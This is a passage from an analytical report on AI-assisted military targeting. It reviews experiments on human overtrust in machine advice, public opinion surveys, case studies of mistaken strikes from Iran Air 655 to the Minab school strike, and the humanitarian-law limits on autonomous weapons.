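In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians.

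A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experiment had 12 such trials, and participants did not learn during them whether they or the robot had been right.

| Measure | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
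| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choice about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People deferred to the robot in most disagreements, and their accuracy fell by about 18 points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. When the robot agreed with them, almost everyone kept their answer and felt surer of it, though the robot's agreement was no evidence that the answer was right.

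The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. An army could therefore remove every humanlike feature from its targeting software and still find that operators reverse their identifications almost as often when the software disagrees.

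Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That seems too demanding, because a participant who felt close to guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about half the time. On average, people in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. If that rating had been accurate, they would have been right to defer to the robot. Their mistake was to rate it so highly without having seen any of its results.

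Participants in the drone test also had no way to check their answers, because the symbol had disappeared and they had to rely on memory. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, people could compare the picture with a guide. Those who changed their answers to match the machine's had started with average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not. People therefore seem to defer heavily to a machine when they are unsure and cannot look again. An operator with a blurred picture and a truck about to enter a barn may be in that position.

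Participants were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. They also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they were still exercising some judgement.

Advice can also change how people weigh lives when there is no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an invented war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended saving the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive.

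These cadets were weighing soldiers' lives against civilians', much as a commander does when judging proportionality. Nearly half changed their choice after a familiar adviser made a recommendation. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. Only 16 of the 30 ended up back at their original choice.

### Which remedies work

The most effective remedies make people think about each case. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, and they resemble the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" used in aviation and medicine. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions significantly less than people who saw only an explanation. However, users often found the most effective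 measures frustrating or cumbersome.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. This is worrying for armies because forcing had succeeded on the task of planning healthy meals, which is less like targeting than judging whether somebody is dangerous. A compulsory pause may also be impractical when an attack drone's battery is running low.

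A milder measure is to have people record a decision before they see the advice. All three of the military identification experiments did this, and Holbrook's participants still abandoned most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Recording an answer therefore doesn't ensure that an operator will stand by it, but it would help an investigator see whether the software had changed the operator's mind.

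*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested showing advice only when it contradicted the person's own answer. People followed the advice less often this way, and when it was wrong they kept 84% of their correct answers. But when the advice was right, they also kept 41% of their wrong answers, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw all the advice. By the experiment's figures, every 100 pieces of wrong advice made people change about 12 correct answers to wrong ones, while every 100 pieces of right advice corrected only about six. The software would therefore have to be right about two-thirds of the time before its advice corrected more answers than it made wrong. Right advice corrected so few answers partly because people had usually found the correct answer already.

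Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy for over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* reports that they can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. That makes sense for target recognition. If the software highlights what it takes to be a gun barrel, an operator can look at that part of the picture and see that it is a drainpipe. A paragraph about how the network weighs shapes and colours would not help the operator check the identification.

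Newer experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations made no significant difference to whether people relied on the right suggestions, but questions from the AI significantly improved this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI teammates, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low. This reduced the rejection of good advice by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, whereas constant explanations made people reject more good advice in one of the tasks. However, this method is meant to correct too little trust, and an army should hesitate to install software that presents more arguments for its advice whenever the operator has doubts.

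Confidence scores help only if they are accurate and people read them properly. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research showing that information about uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when designers present it carefully. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate final decisions when researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was. Exaggerated confidence can help when people are ignoring good advice, but in targeting it would also persuade operators to accept false alarms. A plain warning may be safer, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to pick up a system's biases.

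Armies could also give each operator fewer cases. This would make sense if judgement is a finite resource, as Wood and Rebera argue, but their argument is philosophical, not empirical. The military identification experiments cannot test it, because each participant had only ten or twelve cases. An operator with 140 alarms to check has far more chances to get tired, and by the hundredth may click through a forcing question that seemed useful on the third.

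### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were lethal: identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

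In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the fully autonomous system was rated lowest in every country. People in most countries still leaned slightly towards accepting it, and its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

People's general view of AI was the best predictor of their answers. Those who thought it good for society were much more supportive of its military use, and those readier to use military force were somewhat more supportive. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but had almost no connection with support across all six uses. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest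 that some may fear an enemy will get it first.

The six questions differ in more than lethality and automation. Recommending an evacuation route helps people escape, which would be popular whether a human or a machine did it. The autonomous system was also defensive, and the researchers expect more resistance to an offensive one from people who object on principle. The survey included nobody in Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have direct experience of these weapons. None of the six questions was about an uncrewed supply vehicle, so the results cannot show whether people distinguish between sending a machine into danger and letting it choose a target.

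Research on blame is less directly about combat. Tossell and colleagues summarise studies of moral dilemmas in which people blamed humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. The difference was smaller when the robot seemed more human. Kahn and colleagues cite findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator who expects to be judged this way might hold fire when in doubt, which would protect a farmer in his lorry but could leave a platoon exposed to attack.

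Opinion surveys can show a government what voters will tolerate, and perhaps where a ban would find support, but they can't establish whether a weapon is lawful or can distinguish a bus from a military truck. About 46% of Horowitz and Kahn's participants agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, but their agreement isn't evidence that a particular camera is accurate in snow. Similarly, Tossell and colleagues' summary concerns whom people blame, which doesn't establish who deserves it. People may blame the operator who pressed the button because they have never heard of the engineer who set the threshold.

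### From the laboratory to war

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and it is hard to predict whether soldiers would do better or worse than the volunteers. Volunteers may accept advice carelessly because nothing depends on it, in which case soldiers would do better, but soldiers may also be exhausted, frightened and short of time, and do worse. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful.

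The advice in the military identification experiments was also unrealistic, because it was random. An army would field software that was usually right in its tests, and operators might come to trust it over weeks of good results. An enemy could then exploit that trust with decoys. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* uses a more suitable design, in which a system's reliability drops from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero, while people work with it. A military version could test whether operators notice when the first snow makes their software unreliable.

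The volunteers also had an advantage over the scout drone's operator because they formed their own opinion before the machine gave one. The drone's software puts a box and a label on a vehicle before the operator has had a proper look. An experiment that showed volunteers the label first might well produce more automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that ordinary people should do it in much the same way. The cadets were far better at the task and less easily misled, which counts against this argument. However, the cadets were students in their early twenties who spent about 12 minutes on a survey. Few people in any of these samples are likely to have approved a real strike, and that experience may make people more careful, or simply quicker to press "approve".

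## Case reports of wrongful or mistaken attack

Reports of attacks that went wrong vary greatly in quality. Investigators used the attacking warship's recordings to reconstruct the 1988 destruction of an Iranian airliner almost second by second, but most of what the public knows about AI in recent attacks comes from unnamed officials, journalists and the parties to the war.

### Iran Air Flight 655

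On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) is the official account, to which Fogarty's superiors added comments.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track many aircraft at once, followed the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing steadily. But one sailor's identification console misled the crew when it briefly picked up a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the console kept receiving signals from around the airport unless the sailor moved its range setting by hand.

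The crew had reasons to believe him. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the aircraft was heading towards them and had not answered their warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the label.

Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout directly in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he knew those people to be reliable. The captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time.

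The ship detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. The first false report that the airliner was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

Doctors who advised the investigators suggested that stress had led the petty officer to reject data that did not fit the attack he expected. Senior commanders disagreed about how much his mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching a ship in battle.

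Crowe may be right, but he was not a detached reviewer. He had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, the crew of another American ship, the Sides, judged the airliner non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

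Crist sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, which carried no punishment, for failing to check the information he gave the captain. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline, though the navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

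It would be wrong to call this automation bias. The adviser trusted his colleagues over a machine that was right.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. In March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

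In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Patriot attack on the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their battery was also missing communications equipment that would have given them more information about nearby aircraft. They had about a minute to decide before they fired.

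The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, although a crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control. The task force counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

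Both reports blamed equipment, training and procedures, and neither named an individual for punishment. That seems fair to those who shot down the Tornado, since they followed their rules, though someone had written those rules and approved the classification criteria. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado.

### Lavender and the Gospel

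The best-known reports of AI in the Gaza war come from journalists. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about two systems. The Gospel reportedly recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender reportedly scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants.

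At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 potential targets for apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which summarises the earlier reporting. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". The magazine's sources said officers mainly checked whether the target was a man. They also said the army approved wide use of Lavender after manually checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90% accurate.

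If 90% of the 37,000 names on the list were right, about 3,700 people on it had no such link. Checking the target's sex would have caught hardly any of them. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. The 60 reviews a day that the officer described would have taken him 20 minutes, so he had time to check each name more carefully unless other work filled his shift.

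The accuracy figure is doubtful because nobody has published the sample or explained how the checkers decided who belonged to Hamas. A broader definition of membership would make the same list look more accurate.

The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts may overlap, because a database that ranks people can work as a list of suspects if analysts rarely reject its rankings. They differ mainly on how thoroughly analysts checked the targets.

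Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that its own researchers documented four digital tools Israel used in Gaza that relied on faulty data and rough approximations. This finding supports the general worry, but no public inquiry has traced a specific death to a Lavender score, and nobody is publicly known to have been punished over one. Prospect nevertheless states as fact that the program designated nearly 37,000 Palestinians as militants "with very little human insight or input".

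### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base.

The death toll is disputed. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva soon claimed 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 deaths, while The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes an Iranian-American journalist who objected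 that every figure came from the Iranian authorities and that the number of new graves did not match. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The figures may differ partly because some count only students and others include parents and teachers.

Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the *Los Angeles Times* that the site was entered into the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, with an old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It came out as a recommended target for the first day. On this account, Maven carried forward an error that people had left in a database, rather than misreading an image.

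Many people could have known that the building was a school. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted playground markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website, and online maps labelled it.

The officials said that the order for an overwhelming first strike, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left little time to finalise the list. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the preparation that had once taken hours. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the site had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. If so, the military had years to correct the entry before the strike was ordered, but very little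 time afterwards to notice the error.

Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought that software comparing old and new satellite images might have spotted the school. Six months later, the officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

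These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People made the original error, the software did not catch it, and some staff apparently thought it would. If so, this was automation bias by omission, because the absence of an alarm reassured them. However, all the sources have a stake in the explanation, since officials may want to share the blame with a contractor and the contractor wants to keep selling software. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public maps, according to NDTV, though a person could have checked those maps in a web browser before the attack.

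Until recently, a specialist team might have reviewed the site. But Central Command's staff for reducing civilian harm had fallen from ten people to one, and no one from that staff reviewed it. The officials did not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

The timing of the strikes is uncertain. Fox News cites reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, whereas a munitions specialist consulted by Reuters thought the school and the base were attacked at the same time or nearly so. A 40-minute gap would have given someone a chance to look at the first impact before the second.

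In March a preliminary Pentagon review attributed the strike to a targeting mistake based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the results had not been released. By September officials were saying that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but no report appears to have been published by late November. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the Pentagon found heavy dependence on AI, but the public has only officials' description of that finding.

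A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its published report is not binding. President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody could ever establish what had happened. As of September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility, and there is no public sign that anyone has faced discipline.

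### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old student in al-Qaim, a town in western Iraq. On the night of 2–3 February 2024 he went outside after hearing noise overhead, and an American missile hit a parked car next to him. His brother identified his remains. The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, investigated his death together in *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

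The US does not dispute that it killed him. It sent his family a letter of condolence in January 2025, and a Pentagon report that July confirmed the death of one civilian man. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an incident database, lists one to three civilian deaths from the strikes on that part of al-Qaim.

The role of AI is much less certain. That night American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg the same month that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. When journalists asked about al-Rawi two years later, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

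These statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody recorded which strikes used the software, finding no indication of AI is very weak evidence that it wasn't used. Airwars put a question mark in its headline, which suits the evidence, but Prospect wrote that the investigation had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, calls al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That is closer to the evidence but omits the later denial.

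It is also unclear whether the target was misidentified, since the Americans may have meant to hit the car. Al-Rawi had only just stepped outside, so whoever approved the attack may have been looking at an empty street. If so, any mistake was in the timing or the estimate of danger to bystanders, and better recognition software would not have helped him. The public does not know how long anyone had to decide.

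The military said it had found no errors in its analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. Al-Rawi's brother said the family had received no compensation, and the letter did not mention any steps to hold anyone accountable.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is often cited as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons, and named the Kargu-2 as an example. It added that the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

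The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or identify anyone killed in one. Later in 2021, the manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Human Rights Watch still writes that the drone was "reportedly" used in Libya.

The dispute remains unresolved. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to deny selling such a weapon, and a drone's ability to attack alone does not show that anybody used it that way. Wreckage could identify the model, but investigators would need the drone's software settings or mission log to learn whether a person had approved the target. Without those, nobody can say what the drone detected, how long an operator had to act, or whether a mistaken attack took place.

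### A mistake without targeting software

People also misidentify targets without being misled by software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours.

Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking Ramos's patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. A ricochet nearly blinded one of them. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

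This is his own recollection, written seventeen years later, and it lacks the independent check that an inquiry could provide. It is believable partly because it reflects badly on him. He does not say how many seconds he had to decide, but he stresses that he had air support, good communications and elite soldiers, and "still got it wrong".

His three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see movement as hostile. Similarly, three other crew members on the Vincennes supported the false report of a descent, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view separately.

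Ramos thinks that software comparing his sources and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, because he thinks close combat requires judgement that computation cannot supply. His case is better evidence for the software than for human judgement, though it also shows someone accepting responsibility immediately.

### Where the errors entered

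| Case | Best public evidence | Where the error entered | What human approval did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Official inquiry using recorded data | A stray signal, then false reports from the crew | The captain relied on his adviser |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Official inquiry | Classification rules in the software | The crew accepted the label |
| Lavender | Unnamed officers; the military denies their account | Reportedly, the scores given to people | Reportedly, a 20-second check |
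| Minab | Unnamed officials; investigation unreleased | An outdated database entry | Several stages of review missed it |
| Al-Rawi | Official admission of the death | Unknown | The military says the vetting was sound |
| Kargu-2 | A UN panel's report | No mistaken attack established | Unknown |
| Ranger platoon | The commander's own account | Soldiers' reading of what they saw | The commander agreed with them |

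In the clearest cases, the people who approved the attack received a conclusion without the evidence behind it, so their approval added no second source of information. The captain of the Vincennes heard that an aircraft was descending, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile, and the reviewers in the Minab case saw a military facility on a list.

Useful evidence was sometimes quick to check. The adviser on the Vincennes could have looked at the screen in front of him in a second or two, and searching for the school would have taken a few minutes. Both mistakes happened partly because of time pressure and partly because nobody had the specific job of looking for a reason not to attack.

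The Patriot crew are a harder case because they did check by sending the identification query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the danger. With a minute left and no wider picture of the airspace, they had little alternative to firing except to wait and accept the risk. Tighter classification rules would have helped them more than an order to think carefully.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials think the targeting systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. That is plausible, but software can work as programmed and still pass on an outdated label, so working as programmed is a low standard.

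### Why these cases are a biased sample

Human approval did not catch the error in any of the well-documented cases, but these cases are almost no evidence of how often it does. When a reviewer spots a school on a target list and removes it, no attack follows and there is usually no inquiry. Suppose software wrongly nominates 1,000 targets. Reviewers reject 950 of them, forces attack the other 50, and five of those attacks lead to inquiries. Approval will have failed in all five investigated cases, although it stopped 95% of the errors.

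*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm worker called Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were driving home from an olive press.

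The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If Barakat is right, this may be a far clearer example of AI contributing to a mistaken attack than al-Rawi's death, but the official record contains no admission of a mistake.

Whether a case is investigated thoroughly depends partly on who died. The allied air force that lost a Tornado wanted to know why, and it could examine its own aircraft and question its own personnel. The destruction of an airliner or a school is difficult to ignore. When a labourer is killed in a remote village, the case may be reopened only if a journalist keeps pursuing it, and even then the attacking military usually holds the recordings and decides what to release.

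Dividing known errors by total strikes would not give a reliable error rate. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the war's first month, according to O'Connor, and nobody outside the military has examined most of them. One notorious strike on a school therefore does not imply an error rate of one in 13,000.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examines Somalia, where the US introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. This is a fair challenge to those who advertise AI as a way to protect civilians. But the rise in civilian deaths could have come from the software, more frequent attacks or looser rules, and outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing which strikes used Maven.

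Armies could reduce the bias by reviewing a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and by logging every target that a reviewer rejected. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, found that the assessments have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. Reviewers would need a record of which strikes used the software, and in al-Rawi's case the military says it cannot tell whether it did.

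## Legal and ethical limits on machines choosing targets

International humanitarian law has very few rules written for weapons that select their own targets, and most of those concern mines. Lawyers therefore apply the general rules on attack in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The drafters assumed that people would choose the targets. Lawyers now disagree about whether the text requires this, and philosophers disagree about whether people should choose even if the law doesn't require it.

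### The rules and whom they bind

Articles 48 and 52 contain the rule of distinction. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank passes the first test by its nature, but a hotel, to use an ICRC example, passes it only while troops are staying there.

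Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks that break the rule of proportionality. The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, to prefer the less dangerous of two equally useful targets, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are surrendering, captured, or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

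The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. The core rules on distinction, proportionality, precautions and people out of the fight still bind them as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law may be slightly weaker when an attacker is unsure whether a target is civilian. Under the Protocol, the attacker must then presume that a person, or an object normally used for civilian purposes, is civilian, while the ICRC describes the customary duty as assessing whether there is enough evidence to attack.

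It is less clear that customary law requires weapons reviews. The ICRC presents Article 36 as binding on the Protocol's parties, though it considers reviews essential for every state. The US Army reviews new weapons under its own regulations. The ICRC also wants a fresh review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects targets. By that standard, an autonomous weapon would need another review after a software update that made it worse at recognising trucks in snow.

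None of these rules requires certainty. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares national standards for how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. In the earlier recognition example, 61% of alarms were correct at the highest threshold. Taken alone, Norway's standard would seem to permit an attack on any of the 49 vehicles that triggered an alarm, although 19 were civilian. The duty to check further therefore matters at least as much as the standard of certainty. Sari thinks that no fixed standard is right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause.

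### A truck beside a clinic

Suppose a vehicle stops 30 metres from a village clinic and the scout drone's software labels it "military truck". Enemy guns are shelling the tree line, and the platoon leader suspects the truck is bringing them ammunition. The attack drone has twenty minutes of battery left.

| Question | Articles | What software can supply | What somebody has to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
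| Is this a military truck? | 48, 52 | A label and a score | Whether the other evidence fits |
| Would destroying it now help? | 52 | Its position and direction | The state of the battle |
| Is it on a medical errand? | 12, 21 | Detection of a red cross | What the people round it are doing |
| Is anyone there surrendering or wounded? | 41 | Posture and movement | What those people intend |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | 51, 57 | A blast estimate and a head count | How much harm the advantage is worth |
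| Would another time, weapon or target be safer? | 57 | A comparison of options | How much risk the platoon should bear |

The first question, whether an object is a lawful target, is mostly a matter of classification, but correctly identifying the type of object may not be enough to answer it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it is used that way, so it could be lawful to attack one truck and unlawful to attack an identical one. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike repurposed utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

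The clinic is also evidence about what the truck is carrying. A driver delivering ammunition has little reason to stop there, while one bringing wounded soldiers or bandages has a very good reason. A person who noticed this might look for stretchers before doing anything else. Engineers could program software to look for them too, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

Proportionality is the rule least like a classification task. Suppose a blast model predicts that an attack now would injure four patients, and that an attack on the open road would have a one-in-ten chance of injuring one person. In the ICRC's view, attackers must also count indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, such as patients who go untreated because the blast has closed the clinic. Software might estimate all of this, but there is no agreed formula for weighing injured patients against a truckload of shells.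 The truck's value also changes with the battle, since destroying it might save many of the thirty soldiers if the guns are nearly out of ammunition, but none if the enemy is already withdrawing.

Article 57 would probably require the commander to wait if the truck is likely to move on within twenty minutes and the platoon has cover. If the next shells may kill several soldiers, two careful commanders could decide differently and both act lawfully.

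### Judging each target or judging in advance

Some lawyers argue that a person must make this kind of judgement about every target. Sari cites Richard Moyes, a campaigner for limits on autonomous weapons, who argued in 2016 that because the duties fall on people, a person must apply legal judgement to each military objective at the time of the attack. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, because the law requires discretion that machines cannot exercise.

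The ICRC is less strict, insisting that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful but letting them do so when they activate the weapon. It treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, much as the rules on mines apply from when someone lays one. The user must be able to judge that every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, would be lawful throughout the area and period of use.

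The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on area, duration and number of strikes. It says a person should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. It also wants treaty bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and on those that target people directly.

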